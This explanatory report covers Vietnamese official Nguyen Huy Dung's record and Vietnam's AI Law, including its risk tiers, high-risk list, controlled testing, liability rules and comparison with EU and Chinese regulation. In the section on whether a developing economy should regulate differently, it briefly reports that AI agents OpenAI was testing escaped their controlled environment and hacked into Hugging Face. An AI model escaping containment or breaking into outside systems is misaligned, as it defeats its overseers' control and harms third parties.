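# Nguyen Huy Dung and Vietnam's attempt to manage AI risk without holding back innovation

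## Who is Nguyen Huy Dung, and what has Dung said about regulating AI?

Nguyen Huy Dung (Nguyễn Huy Dũng) is a Vietnamese technology official who became deputy minister of culture, sports and tourism in May 2026. From 2020 to 2024 he was a deputy minister of information and communications. That ministry drafted the Digital Technology Industry Law, the first Vietnamese law with a chapter on artificial intelligence, which the National Assembly passed in June 2025. A separate Law on Artificial Intelligence (AI Law) has been in force since 1 March 2026.

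Both laws reflect the view that a developing country should control AI's risks, leave room for new products, and avoid copying the heavier regimes of richer or larger powers. Risk-tiered rules impose duties that grow with the harm an AI system could do. Controlled testing, also known as a regulatory sandbox, is a time-limited trial of a new product under a regulator's supervision, with some ordinary rules relaxed. Vietnam already has a sandbox for banking, in which a limited number of businesses try out new technologies on a real market, within a fixed scope and with plans to contain the risks, according to VietnamPlus' *First regulatory sandbox boosts inclusive finance, innovation in Vietnam*. Light-touch regulation requires few prior approvals and relies on voluntary standards and checks after a product is on the market. Risk-tiered rules are not necessarily light-touch, since a legislature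 can make the top tier as demanding as it likes.

Dung is connected with this view through the offices he has held. He has made no known public statement on regulating AI. His recorded remarks on AI are about using it for economic growth, and his closest remark to grading by risk, from 2021, is about cybersecurity. He could have discussed regulation in an unreported speech or a Vietnamese trade journal, but the current record doesn't support attributing Vietnam's position to him personally.

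### Career

Dung, born in Hanoi in 1983, is an information technology engineer who studied in Singapore on a full scholarship. Trong Dat of the news site VietnamNet reported that Dung spent 13 years at the Ministry of Information and Communications before his promotion to deputy minister, rising from specialist to director of the Department of Information Security and then director of the Authority of Information Technology Application. He worked on the Law on Cybersecurity and the documents that guide its implementation. He also advised on and edited the National Digital Transformation Programme, the government's plan for moving administration and business onto digital systems. He became deputy minister at 37, and the minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, welcomed him as the IT expert the ministry had long lacked at that rank.

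He left four years later for Thai Nguyen, a province north of Hanoi. *Approving the election results of the Chairman of the People's Committee* (Phạm, 2024) reports that the Communist Party's Secretariat made Dung deputy secretary of the provincial party committee on 27 August 2024, and that the provincial People's Council elected him chairman of the People's Committee, the head of the provincial government, on 6 September. The prime minister approved the result on 14 September.

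Dung next became a full-time member of the party's Central Steering Committee for Science, Technology, Innovation and Digital Transformation. He held that post when the prime minister moved him to the culture ministry, under a decision dated 21 May 2026 that took effect the same day (Chí Long, 2026, *Mr. Nguyen Huy Dung holds the position of Deputy Minister of Culture*). The appointment notices don't say when he joined the committee. The end of his membership is easier to date, because he is not among the 31 members listed in the Ministry of Public Security's *Personnel of Central Steering Committee on Development of Science, Technology, Innovation* (2026), which reproduces a Politburo decision of 30 July 2026. The list includes the culture minister, Lam Thi Phuong Thanh.

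VGP's *New Deputy Minister of Culture, Sports and Tourism appointed* (2026), published on the government's news portal, lists Dung as a former deputy minister of science and technology, almost certainly by mistake. The difference matters because the science ministry was in charge when the AI Law took shape. Tran, reporting the same appointment for VietnamNet, places the same post and duties at the former Ministry of Information and Communications, and Phạm's dates agree. The information ministry closed in February 2025, and most of its technology work passed to the science ministry. By then Dung had been in Thai Nguyen for five months, and he was still chairman there in March. Whoever wrote the notice probably used the successor ministry's name instead of the old one.

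### Where the career meets the two laws

Dung may not have been responsible for the digital technology bill while he was at the ministry. Tran lists his responsibilities as cybersecurity, digital transformation, digital infrastructure, digital government, digital economy and digital society, but not the technology industry, which was the bill's main subject. The August 2024 draft, reproduced in *Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số* on VIBonline, a Vietnamese site for draft legislation, is largely about tax and land incentives, semiconductors, research funding, visas for foreign engineers and special zones for digital firms. The ministry also had a separate bureau for the information and communications technology industry.

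The bill was therefore more likely than not outside Dung's direct responsibility, though no published document settles the question. "Digital economy" is a broad label, and the ministry did not always assign work according to its labels. At a conference in October 2023, the minister put another deputy, Pham Duc Long, in charge of guiding investment in telecommunications networks (Báo Trà Vinh, 2023), even though digital infrastructure appears in Dung's portfolio. None of the notices of Dung's 2026 appointment credits him with a part in either law, whereas the report of his 2020 promotion did credit him with work on the Law on Cybersecurity.

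The early drafts came out of a ministry in which Dung was one of several deputy ministers. Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Digital Technology Industry including testing requirements enters into force*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, dates the opening of the ministry's public consultation to 2 July 2024. AI had a modest place in the August draft that followed, which defined an AI system as a digital technology product that simulates human intelligence and produces content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. Article 5 made it state policy to encourage safe and trustworthy AI across the economy. Article 7 prohibited developing, supplying or using AI to defraud people, discriminate against them, or violate their privacy or other human rights. Both provisions were in the text before Dung left, but they are only weak evidence of his own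 thinking, as opposed to the ministry's.

Dung was no longer at the ministry for any of the later steps. The government submitted the bill to the National Assembly on 25 September 2024, eleven days after the prime minister had confirmed him in Thai Nguyen. The ministry then issued another version, and lawmakers discussed the bill on 6 January 2025, according to *AI Regulations Come into Focus in Vietnam’s Draft Law* (2025), a briefing in which the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins expected adoption in May. The National Assembly passed the law in June, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

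The AI Law is even further removed from his time there. Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam plans to introduce Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that Hung, by then minister of science and technology, announced the plan for it on 15 September 2025. That was a year and a day after the prime minister approved Dung's election. The drafting went fast. VIBonline's *Du thao Luat Tri tue nhan tao* (2025), dated 10 October, is a fifth draft and already defines a "serious incident" in detail, covering harms from deaths to the disruption of essential infrastructure. The National Assembly adopted the law before the end of the year.

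Dung could also have influenced these laws through the party. In December 2024 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, issued Resolution 57, which made science, technology, innovation and digital transformation national priorities. Nhan Dan's *Accelerating Sandbox Mechanism in Vietnam* reports that Tran Van Khai, a National Assembly deputy, argued that the resolution called for a change in how officials manage technology, with sandboxes opening the way for new products. He said the testing provisions of the digital technology bill were still too narrow for this. VietnamPlus' *Resolution No.57* presents the AI Law as a way to carry out the resolution.

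Dung served full-time on the steering committee, the party's body for the fields that Resolution 57 covers. He may have followed the AI Law from there, or even commented on drafts. But without a starting date for his membership, it is not certain that he had joined when the National Assembly voted. No account of the committee's work on the law mentions him, and the committee's positions cannot be assumed to be his.

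### What Dung has said

Dung's closest recorded statement to a regulatory principle comes from a teleconference with provincial officials on 14 May 2021. *Cyber security and safety must be guaranteed during digital transformation* (2021), an article on the website of the police newspaper CAND, reports that he told them to identify which information systems must be secure at all costs and to protect the others through risk management. He also described digital transformation and cybersecurity as two sides of one development.

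The reasoning resembles that behind risk-tiered AI rules. Protection takes money and staff, so officials should apply the strictest treatment where failure would do the most damage and accept some risk elsewhere. But the remark is about defending information systems against attack and breakdown. AI rules deal mostly with harm that a system may do to other people while working as its maker intended, such as unfairly refusing someone a loan, and they put duties on the private firms that sell the system as well as on whoever runs it. The 2021 remark shows that Dung, a former director of information security, was comfortable with the idea of graded protection, but a person can hold that view without having any opinion on AI rules.

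He spoke about AI on 8 June 2023, at a conference in Hue on open data and AI that the ministry organised with the provincial government and the World Bank. Viet Nam News' *Open data and AI* (2023) reports him saying that data is a new and inexhaustible input to the economy, that governments have come to see public data as a resource, and that opening it up helps innovation and cooperation between the state, businesses and the public. The local newspaper Báo Thừa Thiên Huế's *Open Data and Artificial Intelligence for Economic Growth* (2023) adds that he said the party and the state were giving particular priority to developing AI and sharing open data.

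The fullest version of his views on the subject appeared a week later in the Ministry of Information and Communications' *Vietnam chooses to go ‘smart’ with open data, AI* (2023). The article says that Vietnam has chosen to go "smart" rather than fast, so that institutions, firms and individuals can create new value together and give the country a competitive edge. It quotes Dung directly only once, predicting that Vietnam would in this way become a technological country that draws on human knowledge and contributes to it. "Smart" here means using data and AI to find new solutions rather than being cautious, and the article does not mention risk. It also calls for a better legal environment to speed up digital transformation, but does not clearly attribute that call to Dung.

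At the October 2023 conference, Hung told Dung to ask ministries and provinces for about 3,000 people to help build a virtual assistant for civil servants, according to Báo Trà Vinh. The assistant was a Vietnamese-language chatbot from the state-owned company Viettel. The recruits were to regularly ask it questions about Vietnamese law and their own work, because it was expected to improve with use. Hung also invited delegates at the conference to try it. The task involved Dung in one of the government's early large AI projects, but the words and the instruction were the minister's. The exercise was meant to improve a product, and it did not relax any rules or involve a regulator supervising a trial.

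On 28 December 2023, Dung reported the year's results to the National Committee for Digital Transformation. Vietnam Economic News' *Big steps forwards taken in national digital transformation* (2023) covers the report at length and mentions no AI rules. It includes figures on what Vietnamese officials call digital trust. The ministry had checked 4,770 websites and given them a trust label, including 3,823 belonging to state agencies. The authorities had blocked 9,073 sites for breaking the law, 2,603 of them fraudulent. Dung's report did not propose labels like those the AI Law later introduced for AI-generated content.

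The same account reports that 2,074 of 3,192 information systems had an approved safety level. The other 1,118, over a third, still had none two and a half years after Dung told provincial officials to sort their systems by how much protection they needed. Classification is slow even when most of the owners are public bodies that take instructions from central government. Dung did not make the comparison with AI himself, but a regime that depends on sorting private firms' AI products into risk tiers faces the same task with less control over the people doing it.

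In Thai Nguyen, his recorded remarks turned to investment. Hang Nga (2025), in *Chairman Nguyen Huy Dung works with FPT Leader on digital transformation*, reported that he met the leadership of FPT, a large Vietnamese technology company, on 7 March 2025 and called Resolution 57 a "guiding principle" for the province. He asked FPT to consider a data centre and a high-performance computing centre, pointing to the 81,000 students of Thai Nguyen University as a source of staff, and promised favourable conditions for businesses. His requests also covered e-commerce, digital film and the export of tea. These remarks are typical of a provincial chairman seeking investors. They support the growth side of the national policy but do not address risk.

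Dung made no known remarks on AI while on the steering committee or in his first months at the culture ministry. His statements over the whole period are consistent with Vietnam's position, but also with several others, including having no AI law.

### Officials with similar names

Other officials' statements can easily be misattributed to Nguyen Huy Dung, partly because Vietnamese usage refers to people by the last part of their name, so headlines may call several officials "Dung". Nguyen Chi Dung, a former deputy prime minister, signed the decree of 31 December 2025 that implements the Digital Technology Industry Law, according to LuatVietnam's *Decree 353/2025/ND-CP measures to implement Law on Digital Technology Industry* (2025). Ho Quoc Dung, a deputy prime minister, set out five priorities for AI at a forum in Hanoi on 17 July 2026, according to Vietnam Law Magazine's *Deputy PM outlines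 five strategic pillars for AI development* (2026). Pham Tien Dung, a deputy governor of the State Bank, is associated with the banking sandbox.

It matters more not to confuse Dung with Nguyen Manh Hung, who was his minister from 2020 to 2024. Hung presented both bills to the National Assembly and made much of the public case that the AI Law balances innovation and risk. He has since left the science ministry, where Vu Hai Quan was minister by July 2026, but the ministry has kept the same position. At the end of September 2026, it responded to an international call to slow AI development by saying that Vietnam would keep using the technology while building its capacity to govern it in proportion to the risks, according to Viet Nam News' *Science ministry responds to global call to slow AI development* (2026).

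## How do Vietnam's laws grade AI by risk and allow supervised testing?

Vietnam's rules on AI now come almost entirely from the AI Law. The AI chapter (Chapter IV) of the earlier Digital Technology Industry Law set out principles, treated high-risk systems separately and required labels on AI products, but it lasted only two months before the AI Law repealed it. Article 33 of the adopted text, Quốc hội's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), repeals the whole chapter and four related provisions of the older law (Articles 3(9), 4(7), 12(6) and 34(2)(đ)).

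The older law's general sandbox for digital technology remains in force. Depending on its product, an AI start-up may therefore fall under both that sandbox and the one in the AI Law, according to Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*. VOV's *Vietnam to establish national AI development fund* reports that ministries and provinces have been told to review the older law for overlaps.

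Most of the working detail is in two later instruments, Decree 142 and Decision 33. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence including guidelines for controlled testing*, the science ministry opened a consultation on Decree 142 on 9 February 2026. The prime minister signed the decree on 30 April, and it took effect the next day. Decision 33, the prime minister's list of high-risk systems, followed on 30 June and took effect on 15 August. The ministry also planned a second decree for 2026, on a national fund for AI development.

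### From four tiers to three

The drafts of October 2025 had four risk tiers: unacceptable, high, medium and low. The law keeps only the lower three, and Article 7 replaces the unacceptable tier by prohibiting certain acts. It prohibits developing, supplying or using AI to exploit the weaknesses of children, elderly people or other vulnerable groups, or to deceive people with simulated persons and events where the deception is deliberate, systematic and seriously harmful. It also prohibits disabling human control over a system and removing compulsory labels.

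This arrangement fits a law under which firms classify their own products, since no firm would classify its own product as unacceptable. But most of the bans on AI systems depend on the purpose someone builds or uses them for, so a system that manipulates people without anyone intending it to would be hard to bring under Article 7. Another weakness is that the ban on fake content that could seriously endanger national security or public order is broad enough to leave the authorities a great deal of discretion.

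The drafters had also proposed fines, but the final law sets no amounts. Article 29 provides for administrative penalties, criminal prosecution and compensation, and leaves the government to set the administrative penalties. VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) lists the decree's eight chapters, and none is on penalties. Providers are legally responsible for classifying their systems correctly, but neither the law nor the decree specifies the fine for a mistake.

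The law's reach abroad also shrank. The fifth draft, Quốc hội's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), covered AI activities anywhere that affected users or organisations in Vietnam, while the final law covers AI activities in Vietnam. The second draft, on VIBonline, would have required every foreign provider of a high-risk system to appoint a representative in writing. Under Article 14(6) of the final law, such a provider needs a legal contact point in the country, and needs a commercial presence or an authorised representative only if the system requires outside certification. How this applies to a service sold across the border is still unclear, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026).

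### How a firm classifies its system

The provider of an AI system is the person or firm that puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The provider must classify the system by risk before it goes into use (Article 10). That classification also applies to the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. If the deployer changes what the system does and creates a new or greater risk, it must work with the provider to classify the system again.

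Article 9 defines a high-risk system as one that could do significant damage to life, health, lawful rights, public interests or national security. A medium-risk system is one that could confuse or manipulate people because they do not realise they are dealing with AI or AI-made content. Everything else is low-risk. The criteria are the severity of the impact, the field of use, and the number of people affected.

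In practice, a provider hardly has to apply the high-risk definition. Article 6 of Decree 142, reproduced in Nam Dương's *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, classifies a system as high-risk if it is on the prime minister's list. The article's wording makes the list decisive, although Viet An Law's summary can be read to mean that meeting one of the general criteria is also enough. The criteria therefore mainly guide the officials who write the list. The decree took effect on 1 May but the list did not take effect until 15 August, so no system could be high-risk under the decree between those dates.

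The list has 46 entries, of which 31 concern transport. The others cover ethnic and religious affairs (seven), education (three), healthcare (two), banking (two) and the courts (one), according to Vietnam Briefing's *46 High-Risk AI Systems to Face Enhanced Regulatory Oversight in Vietnam*. Recruitment is not among the six sectors, although software that rejects job applicants can damage their interests. A system in a listed sector counts as high-risk only if it matches a specific description.

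Many of the descriptions depend on whether a person approves the outcome. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) gives the example of credit scoring, which is on the list when the software grants loans without independent approval by a credit officer. A bank could apparently leave the top tier by having an officer approve each decision. This would be a safeguard if the officer examined the applications, but an officer who approved several hundred a day would let the bank avoid the rules with little real review.

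Providers of medium- and high-risk systems must prepare a classification file and notify the science ministry through a national AI portal before launch. The notification does not require the ministry's approval, and the portal issues an identification code automatically. A provider that is unsure of a system's risk tier can ask the ministry for guidance. Officials who later find a false or mistaken classification can order a new one or suspend the system's use.

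Firms whose systems were running before March had to submit a notice and a transition plan by the end of June, according to Viet An Law. Tilleke & Gibbins reported on 5 June that the portal still had not launched and that the authorities had announced no formal alternative.

### What providers and deployers owe

A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the requirements of Article 14, before it goes into use and again after any significant change. A registered outside body must assess some listed systems, while providers may assess the others themselves. In both cases, Article 13(3) makes the result a condition of putting the system into use. In May 2026, VCI Legal could not tell which organisations were licensed to carry out assessments.

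The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep technical files and logs, and design the system so that people can supervise it and intervene. Nam Dương's *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?* gives the fuller list from Article 15 of the decree. Training and test data must be suitable and representative, within the scope needed to limit risk, and the provider must tell the deployer about known risks and the conditions for safe operation. The deployer must use the system only for its stated purpose, watch for faults, maintain human supervision and report serious dangers.

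Under Article 29(2), if a high-risk system causes harm even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must compensate the victim. It can then recover the money from the provider or developer if they have agreed to this. The deployer does not have to pay if the victim's deliberate fault caused all of the harm, or in cases of force majeure or urgent necessity. Making the deployer liable spares victims from having to work out which company in the supply chain was to blame, but a small deployer that signed a large supplier's standard contract may be unable to recover the money from anyone.

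The main duty for medium-risk systems is transparency. Providers and deployers must also explain a system's purpose, operation and risk controls when inspectors ask. Officials monitor these systems through reports, sample checks or independent assessments. For low-risk systems, a provider or deployer must give an explanation only when there are signs that it has broken the law or affected someone's rights. Publishing basic information about these systems is voluntary.

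Two sets of duties apply at every tier, the first of which covers AI-made content. Providers must put machine-readable marks in generated audio, images and video. Deployers must visibly label material that imitates a real person's appearance or voice or recreates a real event. These duties had no grace period after 1 May, according to VCI Legal. The visible-label rule exempts technical editing, internal use and research, among other things, and Article 11 lets film-makers and artists label their work in a way that does not spoil it.

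The second concerns serious incidents, such as deaths, severe harm to health or major disruption of public services. The provider must send a preliminary report within 72 hours in an emergency and within five working days otherwise, and a fuller report 15 days later. If nobody can reach the provider, the deployer reports instead. Viet An Law adds that the reporting period starts once the company has enough information to confirm the incident, and that reporting is not an admission of fault. MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026) reports that the government had eased these deadlines from earlier drafts.

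### Controlled testing

Article 21 of the AI Law sets up controlled testing for AI, using the basic procedure from the law on science, technology and innovation. Joining is voluntary. According to Viet An Law, a small or medium-sized firm qualifies if its system has some new element and it submits a plan covering the trial's aims, scope, length, participants and risk controls. The firm must also protect the people the trial affects. Article 21 sets no maximum length, so the parties set the end date in the plan.

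The decree divides trials into three levels, which are separate from the three risk tiers, so a system in the lowest risk tier can need approval at the highest testing level. A provincial People's Committee approves level 1 and 2 trials within its province. Ministries approve those that cross provincial borders or involve their own units. Level 3 trials, which carry high data or security risks, go to the Ministry of Public Security. They include any trial that processes sensitive personal data.

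Under Article 21(2), the authorities may use good trial results to recognise a conformity assessment, or to waive, reduce or adjust the firm's duties under the law. VCI Legal reads the decree more narrowly, saying that relief applies only within the approved scope of the trial and that approval is not a licence to sell the product. On that reading, a firm that finishes a successful trial still has to meet the ordinary rules before a general launch, and can use the trial results as evidence.

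The firm remains liable for harm. If the system directly threatens life or health, or could damage property on a large scale, the applicant needs liability insurance or an equivalent financial guarantee. The supervising authority can suspend or end the trial if it endangers safety, security or people's rights.

No approved AI trial is known as of late 2026, though a provincial approval might have attracted little attention. The banking sandbox suggests that a slow start would be normal. It opened on 1 July 2025, and nearly a year later cumbersome paperwork was still delaying firms, according to Thuận Hiền in *Cutting 40% of appraisal time, removing difficulties for Fintech testing*. The State Bank responded by drafting amendments to shorten appraisals and replace paper records. Article 21 also provides for quick appraisal of AI trials, but sets no deadline.

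### An illustration: software that reads chest X-rays

In a hypothetical case, a small Vietnamese firm sells a provincial hospital a program that marks suspicious areas on chest X-rays, and a radiologist checks each image and signs the report. The firm is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

The firm first checks the prime minister's list, whose two healthcare entries concern surgery and machines that treat patients automatically. Software that only helps to read images therefore does not appear to be high-risk. This is surprising because a missed tumour could kill someone, which is the kind of damage that Article 9 describes. The firm then considers the medium tier, but the system is probably low-risk because the radiologist knows that the marks come from AI and the software does not deal with the public. That could change if the hospital began sending AI-written reports straight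 to patients.

Because its system is low-risk, the firm does not have to notify the ministry or undergo a conformity assessment under the AI Law. It still has to follow the rules for medical products. Article 6 also calls for stricter risk management in healthcare and allows the responsible ministry to add its own requirements.

The firm might still want a supervised trial to win the hospital's confidence. Patients' X-rays are almost certainly sensitive personal data, which would make this a level 3 trial, and the firm would have to apply to the Ministry of Public Security. If it could truly anonymise the images, the provincial People's Committee might be able to approve the trial instead. The firm may also need insurance. It would get technical advice and safety testing under Article 25, but it would have few duties that the authorities could relax, so it might reasonably decide not to apply.

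If the software and the radiologist both miss a tumour and the patient suffers serious harm, the firm may have to file an incident report, although it could dispute whether the software caused the harm. The patient cannot use the no-fault rule in Article 29(2), which covers only high-risk systems, and would have to claim under ordinary civil law.

If the firm and the hospital instead connected the software to a radiotherapy machine that adjusted the treatment without a clinician confirming each change, the system would match an entry on the list. They would have to reclassify it and complete a conformity assessment, and the hospital would become liable for harm even if it had done everything correctly. A trial would then be much more useful, because its results could count towards the assessment.

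### How light are the rules?

Article 5 calls for measures in proportion to risk and encourages voluntary compliance. The law follows this principle for most software. An ordinary business tool needs little beyond a self-classification, and technical standards and the national ethics framework are voluntary for it. Lao Dong's *Artificial Intelligence Law officially takes effect, businesses are more proactive in implementation* cites Tran Van Son, a deputy director of a science ministry institute, who described risk as the basis for setting suitable requirements for each group of systems. The newspaper presents self-assessment and checks after launch as the way to balance control with innovation.

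The rules for the top tier are fairly strict. Compulsory outside certification is a form of prior approval, and even a self-assessment must be completed before launch. Under Article 25, small firms can get free templates and help with assessment costs. This should ease the burden, though how much depends on state funding.

Article 16(5), a less noticed provision, could be more burdensome than the risk tiers. It requires important AI applications in essential sectors to run on national AI infrastructure if the prime minister puts them on a separate list. A firm with a listed application could no longer freely choose where to host it. The provision's effect depends on the length of the list, which could be very short or very long.

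Trade secrets also have weaker protection than Articles 14 and 15 suggest. Those articles let providers explain a system without revealing source code or detailed algorithms. But Article 28 requires firms under inspection to hand over training data and logs, and Article 31 requires officials to keep source code confidential, which implies that they will sometimes have it.

The adopted text could be criticized as too easy to change, which is almost the opposite of the legal rigidity that the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry (VCCI), the national business chamber, warned about. Six of the seven articles in the chapter on risk leave details to the government, and the prime minister can change the high-risk list without the National Assembly's approval. This makes the rules easy to adapt to new technology, but it also means that a firm can design a product for the low tier and find it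 in the high tier a year later, without the legislature having any part in the decision.

The heaviest duties, those on high-risk systems, do not yet fully bind anyone, so nobody can measure what they cost firms or how much harm they prevent. High-risk systems already running on 15 August 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Rahmat Lim & Partners add that systems launched in the six months after 15 August also have until 1 March.

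## Should a developing economy regulate AI differently from the EU or China?

The argument that a developing economy should regulate AI in its own way comes from Vietnamese officials and business representatives. Nguyen Huy Dung has stated none of its premises, and nobody seems to have set it out in full. Its parts appear in speeches, interviews and comments on the drafts of the AI Law, and some are much better supported than others.

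### The argument

Ho Duc Thang directed the science ministry's digital technology institute while the National Assembly was considering the AI Law. He has since argued that double-digit economic growth depends on productivity, and that no technology is better placed than AI to raise it, according to Viet Nam News' *AI and Việt Nam’s growth challenge* (2026). A team led by the economist Tran Tho Dat has modelled scenarios in which, by 2030, AI raises annual GDP growth by 0.72 percentage points if Vietnam adopts it slowly and by 2.05 points if it adopts it fast.

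The government has set targets based on this hope. Viet Nam News' *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence announced* (2026) reports that the strategy, which the prime minister approved on 28 August 2026, aims for an "AI economy" worth about 6% of GDP by 2030 and AI exports of about $5 billion. It also aims for labour productivity to rise by 10–15% in sectors that use AI, for about 60% of enterprises to be using AI by 2030, and for every public employee to use it weekly. For AI research and development, the goal is to be among Southeast Asia's top three countries by 2030 and Asia's top ten by 2045.

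Officials also argue that unclear law holds back investment. Hạo Thiên, in *Artificial Intelligence Law helps Vietnam enter the race to master technology*, writes that firms and research organisations lack a stable legal basis on which to invest, test and expand. Thang accordingly described the spirit of the AI Law as "not to tighten management, but to create a safe, open legal corridor", in remarks carried by VJST, a journal linked to the science ministry. The VJST article, *Law on AI will help Vietnam achieve breakthrough in global AI race* (2025), also reports that about 170,000 Vietnamese businesses, or 18%, were using AI by September 2025, nearly 40% more than a year earlier. Neither law was in force by then, so legal uncertainty was evidently not stopping firms from buying AI tools. It may have done more to deter investors in AI companies, who put only $80 million into the country in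 2024.

Another premise is that Vietnamese firms and agencies lack the money and expertise for heavy rules. Trần (2025), in *Ý kiến đóng góp về dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, warned that self-classification and technical files could make compliance considerably more burdensome. Trần, who advises the technology company FPT Software on responsible AI, expected the burden to be heaviest for companies that supply or adapt many systems around the world, a description that seems to fit FPT better than a start-up. She also asked the drafters to accept outside assessors so that small firms could cope, and to allow a transition of 12 to 18 months, which the final law did. She noted that few people in Vietnam understand both algorithms and regulation, and that even highly developed countries would struggle to apply the EU's rules immediately.

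Some evidence suggests that rules of this kind can drive out small products. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the EU's data protection law led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half. The study supports the claim that compliance costs matter. It cannot show that Vietnam's rules should be lighter, because it did not measure the privacy that users gained and it concerns data protection in rich countries.

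Nguyen Manh Hung, the science minister when the law passed, said that AI models change too quickly to be a good target for regulation, so the law governs applications, behaviour and risks instead, according to VietnamPlus. In a speech at an international event in October 2025, reported by VietNamNet, he called open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, an opportunity for smaller nations to master advanced technology. He said AI had to move through a "narrow corridor" between chaos and control, and that the state's task was to guide innovation rather than slow it. But he also told the assembly that AI could not develop freely outside the law, Lao Dong reported.

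The ministry used similar reasoning in September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower AI development. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their controlled environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The ministry's institute replied that advanced systems bring significant new risks, but one incident does not prove that AI in general is out of human control. It said that people and companies remain legally liable however autonomous a system becomes. Viet Nam News also reports that the ministry called Vietnam's approach similar to the European Commission's, which makes it harder to present that approach as an alternative to Europe's.

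### Vietnam, the EU and China compared

Tran Van Son, a deputy director of the same institute, describes the EU as strict, Japan as putting development first, and South Korea as combining the two but leaning towards encouragement. He told Hạo Thiên that Vietnam's framework offers more safety than South Korea's and conditions for development similar to Japan's. He left out China, although some of the differences between its rules and Vietnam's matter more than those between the EU's and Vietnam's.

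Vietnam and the EU both require an assessment of high-risk AI systems before release, and both let many providers do it themselves. Under the EU AI Act (2024), these include most providers of software for recruitment or credit scoring. The Act requires an outside body to assess some biometric systems, as well as AI in products that already need outside checks, such as many medical devices.

Vietnam and the EU differ mainly in how many systems they classify as high-risk. Recruitment software is high-risk in the EU but not on Vietnam's list. The chest X-ray program that appears to be low-risk in Vietnam would normally be high-risk in the EU, because European law already requires an outside check on such diagnostic software.

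Vietnam's rules are stricter than the EU's in some respects. The EU Act originally applied most high-risk duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit. Under that proposal, Vietnamese banks with high-risk systems would have to comply three months before European ones. The EU Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Vietnam gives existing systems extra time to comply but does not exempt them.

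China concentrates its pre-release checks on AI services offered to the public that could shape opinion or mobilise people. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023), providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, this works much like a licence. Vietnam has no equivalent for an ordinary chatbot. The provider only has to classify the chatbot's risk and, if it is medium, notify the ministry.

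General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform many tasks. Since August 2025 the EU has required their developers to keep technical documentation, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report incidents. The European Commission gained powers to enforce these duties in August 2026.

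Vietnam nearly adopted similar rules. Its autumn 2025 draft set basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter duties, including adversarial testing, for those that posed "systemic" risks, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law racing toward regulation with EU inspirations*. The law adopted in December has no separate duties for general-purpose models. Their developers must deal with and report serious incidents, but the law otherwise treats them mainly as something for the state to fund, with priority for models in Vietnamese and minority languages (Quốc hội).

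China also regulates the service more than the model, but its rules cover more of the development process. Providers of public generative AI services must use lawfully obtained training data and are responsible for what the services produce.

**Penalties.** The EU can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a prohibited use of AI. For most other breaches the maximum is €15 million or 3%, and small firms face the lower of the two figures. China's generative AI measures mostly rely on penalties in other laws. The heaviest of these, under its personal information law, can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover.

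Vietnam has scaled back its planned fines. The draft that Hung presented in November 2025 allowed fines of up to 2% of annual revenue for severe violations and 2% of global revenue for repeat offenders, according to VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings*. It capped ordinary administrative fines for organisations at 2 billion dong (about $82,000). The final law contains no amounts. A separate draft decree on the digital technology industry proposes a maximum of 200 million dong (about $8,000) for organisations, according to index.vn's *Draft regulation proposes maximum administrative fines of up to 200 million VND*. That decree may not apply to AI, but a similar ceiling would do little to deter a multinational, and the power to suspend a system would deter it much more.

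Vietnam is closer to China than to the EU on state control of content. The EU's rules on AI-made content mainly concern transparency and leave illegal speech to other laws. China requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bars content that could undermine state power. Vietnam's AI Law requires AI to respect the country's ethical standards and cultural values. It also prohibits using AI for anything that another law forbids, so existing restrictions on political speech, including the criminal offence of spreading information against the state, also apply to AI use.

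Vietnam differs from China mostly in timing. Its authorities can punish a provider or user after content appears, but the AI Law does not require providers to test a chatbot's political answers before launch. This is cheaper for developers, though they still have to guess what an official might later find unacceptable.

Morrison Foerster counts as many entries on Vietnam's high-risk list for ethnicity and religion as for healthcare, education and banking combined. Concern with public order probably explains this too.

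By contrast, Vietnam sided with the EU on the call to slow AI development. China rejected the call outright, according to Dân trí's *Trung Quốc bác bỏ kêu gọi hãm tốc độ phát triển AI* (2026).

### Is it really a separate path?

Lawyers who have studied Vietnam's draft and enacted AI law see a strong European influence. Baker McKenzie says the draft's risk tiers mirror the EU AI Act and its model rules draw heavily on EU concepts. Le and Do, in *Vietnam's first standalone AI Law*, call the enacted law a clear case of the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules to countries that are not obliged to adopt them.

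The reply is that Vietnam borrowed the EU's structure but removed much of the regulatory burden. Between October and December 2025, the drafters dropped the duties on general-purpose models and the revenue-based fines, two of the provisions that would have affected large technology companies most. Le and Do themselves describe the result as favourable to innovation. This defence is fair, but it supports only the claim that Vietnam has a lighter version of the European model, rather than a different model of regulation.

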